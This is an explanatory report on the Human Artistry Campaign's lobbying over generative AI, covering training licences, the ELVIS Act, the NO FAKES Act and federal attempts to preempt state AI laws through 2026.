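# The Human Artistry Campaign and its influence on AI governance

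## What is the Human Artistry Campaign, and what does it want?

The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative-industry trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that lobbies on artificial intelligence. Its members represent groups including record labels, music publishers, actors, musicians, authors, photographers, news publishers and professional athletes. The coalition wants AI developers to get permission before imitating a performer or training a model on copyrighted work, to pay for both, and to keep records of what they used. It is mainly concerned with generative AI, which produces text, images, video or music after training on very large collections of existing works. It does not oppose AI as such.

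The founders announced the campaign on 16 March 2023 at South by Southwest, an annual festival and conference in Austin, Texas, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than 40 organisations joined at the start, according to *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), the launch release from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). Most were music bodies, including the RIAA, which is the trade association of the US record companies; the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA); and the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. The list also included the AFL-CIO, which is the main American union federation; the performers' union SAG-AFTRA; the American Federation of Musicians; the Authors Guild; the Association of American Publishers; and the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey.

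Membership passed 70 within weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’*. TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI* put it at 150 organisations in 33 countries by the Hollywood strikes of summer 2023. The campaign's 23 May 2025 letter to US Senate leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, gave a figure of more than 180 in 34 countries. Most of the growth therefore came in the first half-year. The film studios and streaming companies were not members in 2023, and TheWrap reported that they had refused to sign the campaign's principles.

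### Who speaks for it, and who pays

The campaign's public face is Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folklorist. The campaign hired McTier in 2023 as "explainer-in-chief", and McTier is now a senior advisor. According to TheWrap, the coalition had no chief executive in 2023 and worked by consensus.

It is not clear who runs the campaign day to day or who funds it. The copy of the launch release with the campaign's contact details (Human Artistry Campaign, 2023) lists a website and an email address, but no director, legal entity or source of funding. The 2025 letter doesn't list a director, legal entity or source of funding either.

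Trade journalists trace the coalition to the record business. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* page credits the RIAA and the NMPA with forming it, and Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) calls it "instigated by the US record industry". The Recording Academy said it launched the campaign jointly with SAG-AFTRA, the RIAA, the NMPA and SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties.

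There is some evidence that the campaign is separate from the RIAA. The RIAA lobbies Congress and state legislatures in its own name, including on artists' rights to their voice and likeness. Neither the RIAA nor the NMPA was among the 33 organisations that signed the 2025 letter "as members of the Human Artistry Campaign". The campaign can evidently act without the RIAA's signature, but these documents don't show whether it could act against the RIAA's wishes or without its money.

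### Seven principles and three demands

The founders published seven principles at the launch. Two express the view that technology has long served human expression, that AI will too, and that works made by people will keep their place in culture. The third and most important would require developers to license the copyrighted works they train on, including those already used in any pre-trained model they adopt. Developers would also need performers' and athletes' consent, at a fair market price, for specific uses of their voices and likenesses. Under the remaining four, governments would create no new copyright exemptions for AI, reserve copyright for human creativity, expect record-keeping and labelling from developers, and include creators in policymaking.

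This list includes three demands that people often treat as one. The campaign wants consent before anyone makes a digital replica (a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance). It also wants consent and payment before a developer trains on a work, usually through a training licence (permission, normally paid, to train on copyrighted material). Finally, it wants developers to disclose what they used.

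Suppose a company copies a singer's albums to train a music model, and a user then asks the model for a new song in the singer's voice.

Under copyright law, the claim over the copying belongs to whoever owns the recordings, often the label, and separately to whoever owns the songs. The singer may own neither. The company will probably plead fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and the result may depend on how it got its copies. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026) cites litigation against the AI company Anthropic, where a federal judge found that training on copyrighted books was fair use but still held the company to account for taking millions of books from pirate sources. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the case, according to IPWatchdog's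 *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft*.

The imitation raises a different claim. The new song need not contain any existing recording, so the copyright in the albums does little to stop it. The singer can instead rely on the right of publicity, a person's right, mostly under state law, to control commercial use of their name, image or voice. This right starts with the singer, and the label does not acquire it just by owning the recordings. As The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) puts it, "A copyright license is not a license of personal identity." The Trichordist is an artists' rights blog and a founding member of the campaign, so it is not neutral, but the distinction does not depend on its position. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act addresses this kind of claim by protecting voice and likeness against unauthorised AI imitation, and the proposed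 federal NO FAKES Act would do so by giving every person a right over digital replicas of themselves.

Disclosure matters most for copying during training, because outsiders cannot observe it the way they can hear an imitation. An owner who cannot show that a developer used a recording has little basis for a lawsuit. Neither copyright nor the right of publicity requires developers to list their training material, so compelling them to do so takes a separate transparency law. In the 2025 letter, the Human Artistry Campaign warned that without such state laws, creators would find it "difficult or impossible to prove this theft has occurred".

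Winning one of these points therefore does not win the others. A training licence from a label covers copying the albums but does not by itself permit anyone to clone the singer. A strong law on voice cloning would protect the singer but probably not the session drummer on the same albums, whose playing also went into the model.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, matters to the campaign because the right of publicity and the disclosure rules it relies on come largely from the states. The campaign objected to the 2025 budget bill's proposed moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws because displacing state protections without a national standard would leave performers with less protection than before.

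### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The campaign turned its public effort to AI training on 22 January 2026, when it launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Creators posted a banner of television static on social media, and newspapers ran full-page advertisements with the same message. The declaration accuses some of the biggest technology companies of building AI platforms from creators' work without permission, and calls this "theft, plain and simple". IPWatchdog counted nearly 800 individual creators who backed it at the start, including Bonnie Raitt, Chaka Khan, Billy Corgan and members of R.E.M. The Authors Guild listed Jonathan Franzen, Jodi Picoult and George Saunders among the writers. Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff in the case against Anthropic, also signed.

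*“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), published in Allegro, the magazine of the New York branch of the American Federation of Musicians, gives the fuller statement of the campaign's position. The campaign wants developers to license what they train on and creators to keep a right to opt out of training. The second demand is a little odd next to the first, because a copyright owner could simply refuse to grant a license. An opt-out would mainly help people who do not own their copyrights, such as a singer whose label is willing to license their recordings, but the statement does not make clear whether the campaign intends this. In 2023, TheWrap had described the campaign's aim as an opt-in system.

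The campaign also argues that licensing would help the United States compete in AI. It says generative models need a steady supply of good new human work, and that if developers take that work without paying, fewer people will be able to afford to make it. Future models will then have to train increasingly on machine output, which risks "model collapse", a decline in the quality of models that learn from other models' output.

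The argument is coherent, but the campaign offered no estimate of how far human output would fall or how much that would hurt the models. The argument also leaves out the cost of licensing, which a developer in a country that requires no licence could avoid while training on the same American songs and novels. It probably makes more sense as an answer to politicians than as economics, since Complete Music Update identified one of the campaign's audiences as lawmakers who might rewrite copyright law in the technology companies' favour.

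McTier's side had better evidence for the narrower claim that licensing is practical, since companies that call it unworkable have competitors who already do it. This does not prove that the law requires a licence, because a company may also sign one to end or avoid a lawsuit.

### The labels' deals

Several of the best-known deals involve the three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner. None is on the founding list under its own name; the RIAA represents them. The major labels sued two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, in 2024, and the disputes then began to lead to business deals.

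- Universal announced a settlement with Udio in October 2025, the date given in ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026). Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026) likewise places Universal's and Warner's first agreements with the AI companies in autumn 2025.
- On 9 September 2026 Suno released its v6 models in partnership with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).
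- A day later the voice-AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced a multi-year licensing agreement with Universal, beginning with a platform on which fans will remix tracks by participating artists.

Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such agreements as a way to turn AI music companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. But Universal and Sony have no deal with Suno, and on 18 September 2026 they filed a second suit against it over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

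The labels sued and negotiated on their own behalf, as companies with catalogues to protect, and would have had reason to do so even if the campaign had never existed. The deals do affect the campaign's claim to speak for creators in general, because they raise the question of who gets the money.

### Whom does the coalition represent?

In February 2026, Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation and Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, an open-internet advocacy group, criticized the coalition. They argue that members such as the RIAA and the Authors Guild have long sought rules that benefit labels, publishers and media companies first. They cite the industry's use of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets rightsholders have material taken off websites. In 2007 Universal used it against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. Another label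 used it against a Harvard professor's lecture on remix culture.

Hogg and Garcia expect that compulsory licensing would likewise favour large rightsholders, which have catalogues to license, and large technology companies, which have the staff and money to negotiate. Independent artists, small labels, start-ups and researchers would be marginalised. Hogg and Garcia also object to the word "theft" because it covers scraping, training and infringing output, which raise different legal questions.

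A supporter of the campaign replied in March in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*, dismissing the two organisations as proxies for the technology industry and the takedown cases as old and hand-picked. The supporter's better argument is that if training needs no licence, independent artists have no control over the use of their work and "nothing to offer in a negotiation". The supporter also argues that large-scale licensing of independent work already exists and could extend to AI once developers accept that they have to pay, and cites the campaign's 180 members and 1,000 signatures as proof that individual creators and creative companies "have never been more united".

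The point about bargaining power is sound. An artist with a weak claim to licensing money is still better off than one with no claim, and Hogg and Garcia do not really explain how small creators would gain if nobody needed permission to use their work. But the claim of unity looks weaker in hindsight.

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a founding member of the campaign, sued Universal and Warner companies in federal court in New York. The union alleges that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying or paying the session musicians who played on them. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the case depends on a clause in the musicians' collective agreement about "new uses" of recordings. The union says that AI training is a new use, which would require the labels to notify the musicians and negotiate their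 pay. The labels replied in August that the clause sets no rate for AI and that the matter should be settled through collective bargaining. In September the union pointed out that the same labels had sued Suno and Udio in the name of human creators. At that time, the judge was still considering the labels' motion to dismiss.

In the same month as the lawsuit, artists', songwriters' and managers' organisations published an open letter against record companies and publishers that enrol artists in AI uses unless they object, or make AI clauses a condition of signing. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) lists five of the campaign's founding members among the signatories, including the Music Artists Coalition and the Black Music Action Coalition.

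The campaign's principles require the performer's consent for the use of a voice or likeness, but for training they require approval and a licence "from the copyright owner", who in recorded music is often a label. They contain no rule on how the owner should share the proceeds. The criticism that the coalition serves large rightsholders is therefore serious for training but much weaker for voice cloning, where the right begins with the performer. The musicians' union was due to resume contract talks with the major labels on 3 November 2026. It was asking for consent, credit and compensation, the same "three Cs" that McTier had used in 2023 to sum up the campaign's position.

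## What has it won on voice cloning, and with whose help?

Tennessee gave the music industry its first state law against AI voice cloning a year after the campaign's launch. Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on 21 March 2024, with the country singer Luke Bryan in attendance. JD Supra, a legal news service, called Tennessee the first state to protect voices in this way.

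### What the ELVIS Act added

Tennessee already had a right of publicity statute, the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984. It covered a person's name, photograph and likeness but did not mention the voice, as the law firm Manatt explains in *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*. It also dealt mainly with advertising and promotion, so it gave singers little protection against someone who cloned their voice and released a song.

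The ELVIS Act extended protection to a person's voice, whether real or simulated, if listeners can readily identify whose it is. It also makes anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness liable if they know that person has not authorised it, whether or not the use is an advertisement. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the law applies to everyone, not just musicians, and expressly exempts fair use and speech protected by the First Amendment.

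The Act also makes companies liable for distributing software or services whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. This would probably cover a website that sells a ready-made clone of one singer, but not a general speech model that can imitate anyone from a short sample. A cloning service whose customers mostly imitate celebrities is a less clear case.

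There is little evidence of what the campaign itself did to get the law passed. *ELVIS Act Signed Into Law*, from the radio trade outlet RAMP, quotes a statement McTier issued that day applauding the signing, which shows that the campaign supported the law but not that it lobbied for it. The wider music industry clearly mattered. Lee signed the bill alongside music professionals, and the announcement, *PHOTOS* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024), credited music with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of the state's economy. A Tennessee governor has good reason to listen to an industry of that size, with or without a national coalition.

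### California, Illinois and New York

Other states soon passed laws of their own. California's AB 2602, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored, regulates contracts. Under it, an employer can't enforce a clause that would replace a performer's work with a digital replica if the clause describes the uses too vaguely and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or a union. New York's Senate Bill 7676B is very similar. Illinois came closer to Tennessee's approach with House Bill 4875, which extended liability under the state's right of publicity to people who knowingly distribute an unauthorised digital replica. All three laws took effect on 1 January 2025.

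California's law is a success for SAG-AFTRA, a founding member of the campaign. It is not clear that the campaign did anything for these three laws in its own name.

### How the NO FAKES Act would work

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, are lead sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, with Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis. Representatives Maria Salazar and Madeleine Dean lead the House version. The sponsors often cite "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd that drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it.

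The current Senate bill is S. 4591, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the Judiciary Committee amended in June. It has eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors. It would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. To count as a digital replica, an imitation has to be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as that person, so a cartoon or a loose soundalike would probably fall outside the definition.

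People could license this right, but they could not sell it during their lifetime or lose it in bankruptcy. A licence would last at most ten years, and the person would have to sign a written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the uses. For minors, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve. These rules would not apply where a union agreement already deals with digital replicas.

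After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could then renew it every five years, up to a limit of 70 years, by showing recent public use of the voice or likeness. The committee made renewal easy for recording artists' estates by letting the continued sale of an old album count as use.

The bill would also let a record company sue over a clone of an artist if the company has an exclusive contract for the artist's services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. It has no rule on how the company and the artist would divide any money from the suit.

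**Liability.** A person or company would be liable for knowingly making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Toolmakers would be liable only for a product or service that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its primary design purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people.
- It has little other commercial use.
- The company markets it for that purpose.

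The maker of a general music or video model would therefore not be liable merely because a user cloned somebody with it.

Under a notice-and-takedown system, a platform would avoid liability by removing material as soon as is feasible after a valid complaint. The complaint would have to identify the person and the material, and include a good-faith statement that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. Sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the removed material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. Platforms would have no other duty to monitor what users post.

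The person who posted the material could send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake. The platform could restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sued. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* calls this process the most significant change in the 2026 version, because earlier versions gave users no formal way to contest a removal.

The procedure favors complainants, though. A complainant can sign electronically, while the user has to sign by hand in front of a notary, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and make the statement under penalty of perjury. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the material. Complainants do face one serious deterrent, since a knowingly false notice would cost them at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood.

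The bill exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage, and in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works may also use them, with some fictionalisation, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a clone as AI-generated would not be a defence.

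**Damages.** A successful claimant could recover either actual losses plus the profits from the replica, or the following fixed amounts, whichever is greater:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

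Suppose a platform ignores a valid notice listing 200 copies of one cloned song, and a court finds that it made no good-faith effort to follow the rules. At $5,000 a copy, it would owe $1 million, which the cap reduces to $750,000. If it had a working takedown system that failed in this case, it would owe $25,000 for the same song. Most of the financial pressure is therefore on platforms that do not try to comply.

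The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, but preserve claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, including its rule on cloning tools, and so would the Illinois law, which took effect one day before the cut-off. States could still pass laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. But Tennessee probably could not strengthen its protection for singers later, and a state that had not acted by the cut-off could not adopt the same protection.

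### Why AI companies support it

OpenAI and IBM endorsed the bill when the senators first introduced it in July 2024, according to the announcement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals’ Voices and Likenesses* (2024). YouTube joined them for the April 2025 version, and Music Business Worldwide also counted Adobe, Amazon and Google among the supporters. OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok endorsed the 2026 version, according to the office's later announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Spotify welcomed the improvements but said there was "still work to do".

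Revisions made the bill easier for technology companies to accept. The sponsors circulated a draft in October 2023 and added protections for platforms and toolmakers before introducing the bill in 2024, according to Manatt's *Senators Officially Introduce NO FAKES Act with Digital Replica Right*. The 2025 version stated explicitly that platforms need not monitor for replicas, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The law firm O'Melveny mentions the clearer rules for online services alongside the new backing from Google and YouTube.

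Toolmakers' legal exposure also shrank. Under the *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), producing an unauthorised replica could lead to liability even if nobody published it. The 2026 text covers only making one available to the public. The 2024 text protected general-purpose toolmakers only from secondary liability (responsibility for what their users do), while the 2026 text also protects them from direct liability.

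The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the companies' support depended on some of these changes. The clearest evidence is from YouTube, which said it had worked closely with the sponsors, the RIAA, and the Motion Picture Association "to push for a shared consensus".

A company can support this bill and still resist training licences because the bill regulates a model's outputs, not its training data. YouTube praised it for dealing with "AI-generated outputs" and for relying on notices, without which a platform cannot easily tell an authorised replica from a fake. YouTube already lets people request the removal of synthetic content that imitates them, so the new duties would probably be easier for it to meet than for a competitor starting from nothing. The bill would also spare companies a growing set of different state rules.

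A training licence, by contrast, could mean paying for millions of works, including works by people whose voices the model never imitates. David Israelite, the head of the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed the 2026 bill but said that creators still needed "protections against unlicensed training". The American Federation of Musicians called it "an essential first step" and asked for other measures to protect session musicians.

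The campaign's part in the federal bill is better documented than its part in Tennessee. Blackburn's office said in 2024 that the campaign had gathered support from across the creative community, and pointed to a campaign press release with dozens of supportive quotes. The music site The Needle Drop, citing Variety, reported that campaign representatives joined Google, YouTube and the RIAA at the 2025 press conference for the bill. The campaign also endorsed the 2026 version.

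The campaign seems to have helped most by showing that support was broad. The RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, apparently handled the bargaining with YouTube.

### The free-speech objection

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. In *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, the RIAA welcomed a "broad consensus" and noted that the White House's legislative framework for AI also supported the bill.

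The consensus was weaker than the vote suggests. According to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, from the consultancy Cogent Strategies, Republican senators Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the same meeting, and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burden on platforms. None of them forced a recorded vote.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group known as FIRE, made a fuller case against an earlier version. It argues that the right of publicity has traditionally covered plainly commercial uses, such as advertising and merchandise, and that the bill would turn this narrow protection into a broad property right over expression. People would need permission even for speech that is neither fraudulent nor defamatory, and existing law already punishes fraud and defamation. FIRE also objects to giving people control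 over how others portray them in history.

In June 2026 FIRE signed a joint letter against the bill with other civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also signed, publicised the letter in *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News*.

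The sponsors reply that the bill already exempts news, satire and commentary, and that the new counter-notice procedure lets users defend lawful speech. Coons said the 2026 version strengthened the protections "without compromising Americans’ free speech rights". The sponsors also argue that existing law has not kept up, and that the victims include ordinary people, such as a Baltimore school principal whose voice a colleague cloned to fake racist remarks.

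The exceptions are broad enough to answer much of FIRE's objection in court, but they help less before a case gets there, when a platform has to decide what to remove. A platform risks damages if it wrongly leaves up a clone, while the bill sets no penalty for wrongly removing a parody. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not if it recognised a replica and reasonably believed it was satire. Extending the limit to reasonable mistakes about the exceptions would meet part of the objection without weakening the claim against whoever made the clone.

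### Blocked in the Senate

Blackburn tried to pass the bill on 30 September 2026 by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The article describes his objection as part of a long-running rift between the two senators over how to regulate AI, so free speech may not have been his only reason. Cruz objected again on 17 November.

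After an objection, Senate leaders could still schedule a debate and a vote on the bill, but that takes floor time, and opponents could force the sponsors to find 60 votes. The House would also have to pass the bill.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed both chambers by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again. The 2024 version lapsed this way on 3 January 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

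## Did the fight over voice cloning protect other state AI laws?

The dispute between Blackburn and Cruz goes back to 2025, when Cruz wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Blackburn objected that this might disable Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal. The vote also spared state laws on subjects such as political deepfakes, automated rent-setting and AI in government. Worries about voice cloning probably helped defeat the proposal, but they were only one of several causes, and some creators' groups have since shown that they could accept preemption on the right terms.

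### The 2025 moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

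The campaign wrote to the Senate's leaders the next day. It warned that the moratorium would put state deepfake laws at risk, along with proposals to eliminate discrimination and bias in AI, and would override laws that make developers disclose their training material. The campaign accepted that a uniform federal standard can make sense, but said that Congress normally "enacts a baseline of federal protection" before it overrides the states, and this bill contained no baseline.

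Most of the 33 signatories represented people who perform or create for a living. They included SAG-AFTRA, Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians, the Recording Academy, and associations of songwriters, voice actors and choreographers. A2IM, which represents independent record labels, also signed.

The Senate version also made federal broadband money depend on a state's compliance. Blackburn attacked the plan at a press conference with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, Blackburn called the ELVIS Act "groundbreaking work" and asked what would happen to artists during ten years without enforcement. Attorneys general from 40 states had already written to congressional leaders about their concerns.

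Cruz, who chaired the committee, said the text did not "impact in any way the Elvis Act", as quoted in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which spared state laws only if they imposed no substantive requirement on AI systems and counted civil liability as such a requirement. The ELVIS Act makes companies liable for distributing voice-cloning tools.

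On 29 June, two days before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise with three main changes:

- The moratorium would last five years instead of ten.
- Only a new $500 million fund would depend on a state's compliance.
- States could still enforce general laws on unfair business practices, children's online safety, and the unauthorised use of a person's name, image or likeness, provided these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

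The deal lasted about a day. On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. Blackburn said the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. the next morning.

The senators were less united than the 99–1 vote suggests, because Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

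### Why the compromise left the ELVIS Act exposed

The new exemption named likeness laws, but its condition could have excluded the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn wanted to save. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the condition a loophole that left "even the ELVIS Act" subject to the moratorium. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, said this was because a law that protects people from harm by AI will usually burden AI more than it burdens anything else.

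Suppose a singer in Tennessee sues a company whose app mainly clones famous voices. If the singer wins, the company may have to close, while businesses that don't use AI carry on. The company could argue that this burden is disproportionate. The singer would reply that it is fair, because unauthorised cloning is the harm the law exists to prevent.

A court might well have agreed with the singer. The ELVIS Act's general protection for a person's voice would also have been easier to defend than its rule on cloning tools, because the protection applies whether or not the imitator uses AI. But a coalition of more than 130 organisations pointed out that states would have had to prove their laws met the condition. It expected companies to challenge "nearly any state law in court", and the threat of litigation can discourage a state from enforcing its law even when it would eventually win.

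The condition applied equally to laws on children's online safety, so child-safety groups and creators had the same reason to reject the text.

### Did creators' concerns decide the vote?

There is good evidence that voice-cloning laws mattered in the fight over the moratorium. Blackburn cited the ELVIS Act before the compromise, and Cruz offered an exemption for likeness laws to win her support. Fellow Republican Lindsey Graham told Privacy Daily that he was trying to resolve the two senators' dispute because Blackburn thought the text might "deny copyright protections". Cynthia Lummis, also a Republican, expected to keep supporting Cruz if the moratorium exempted laws like the ELVIS Act. Cruz later said the provision could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN.

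But Blackburn had accepted an exemption for creators and then left the deal anyway. Creators' concerns could still have been the reason, because the exemption was defective. However, she didn't single them out when she explained her decision. She warned that technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and advocates for all three groups were pressing senators at the time.

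The conservatives were especially effective. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty", and he texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it. The Associated Press attributed the outcome to Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, likewise called hostility to those companies "the differentiating factor".

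Blackburn's vote alone probably could not have defeated the moratorium. Republicans could lose three of their own votes and still keep a majority, according to Privacy Daily, which named Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul as senators defending states' rights. The moratorium could have passed without all three if every other Republican had supported it. Blackburn's withdrawal probably did more damage than her vote because it ended the compromise that hesitant colleagues could have supported.

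The ELVIS Act therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it gave a Republican from a music state a concrete reason to hold out against the moratorium. That kept the moratorium in doubt while a much broader opposition grew. If governors and conservative activists had not also opposed it, a better-drafted exemption might have saved it.

The campaign's own contribution is harder to identify. It sent its letter early, and after the vote it thanked Blackburn and Cantwell for their "steadfast support" (Music Business Worldwide, *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*). The RIAA (2025) praised the two senators in a separate statement. Neither statement shows that music groups persuaded Blackburn to abandon the compromise. The organising work of Americans for Responsible Innovation is better documented. *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA*, published by the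 group, describes how it helped to assemble the coalition of 130 organisations and another of 260 state legislators, and to gather more than 25,000 petitions from voters.

### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited deepfakes of artists among its objections. The Directors Guild of America had not signed the campaign's letter in May, but said in its *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) that it joined "other creative rights advocates" in opposing the attempt. According to JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, Congress left preemption out of the bill, and the administration turned to executive action instead.

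Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025) says the order would leave alone state laws on children and on governments' own use of AI. The order contained no comparable promise for likeness laws. However, an executive order cannot override state law as a statute can. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, so the order's force depends on lawsuits and the threat of losing money.

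**Blackburn's draft.** On 18 March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a single federal "rulebook" for AI. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had worked on it with the White House. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft included the NO FAKES Act, stated that unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use, and let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

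It is less clear how much state law the bill would have displaced. An earlier summary described the bill as preempting state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, and "largely" preempting state laws on digital replicas, according to the National Law Review. But in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, lawyer Brenda Leong told Duball that the March draft's main preemption clause preserved "generally applicable" state laws. She expected state rules on bias audits, transparency and automated decisions to survive.

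Two days later, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. It also suggested letting rightsholders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaching competition law. It offered much less on training than Blackburn had. The administration said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material was lawful, and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts.

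The framework would let states keep their generally applicable laws, including those against fraud and harm to children, but stop them from regulating AI development, which could threaten state laws that require developers to disclose their training data. The framework would also stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully, which might weaken the ELVIS Act's rule on cloning tools.

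By June 2026, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a bill to combine preemption of state laws with the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, described a three-year block on state AI laws in exchange for the other measures. Blackburn's spokesperson described a narrower "limited subject-area preemption" of some AI and child-safety laws, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

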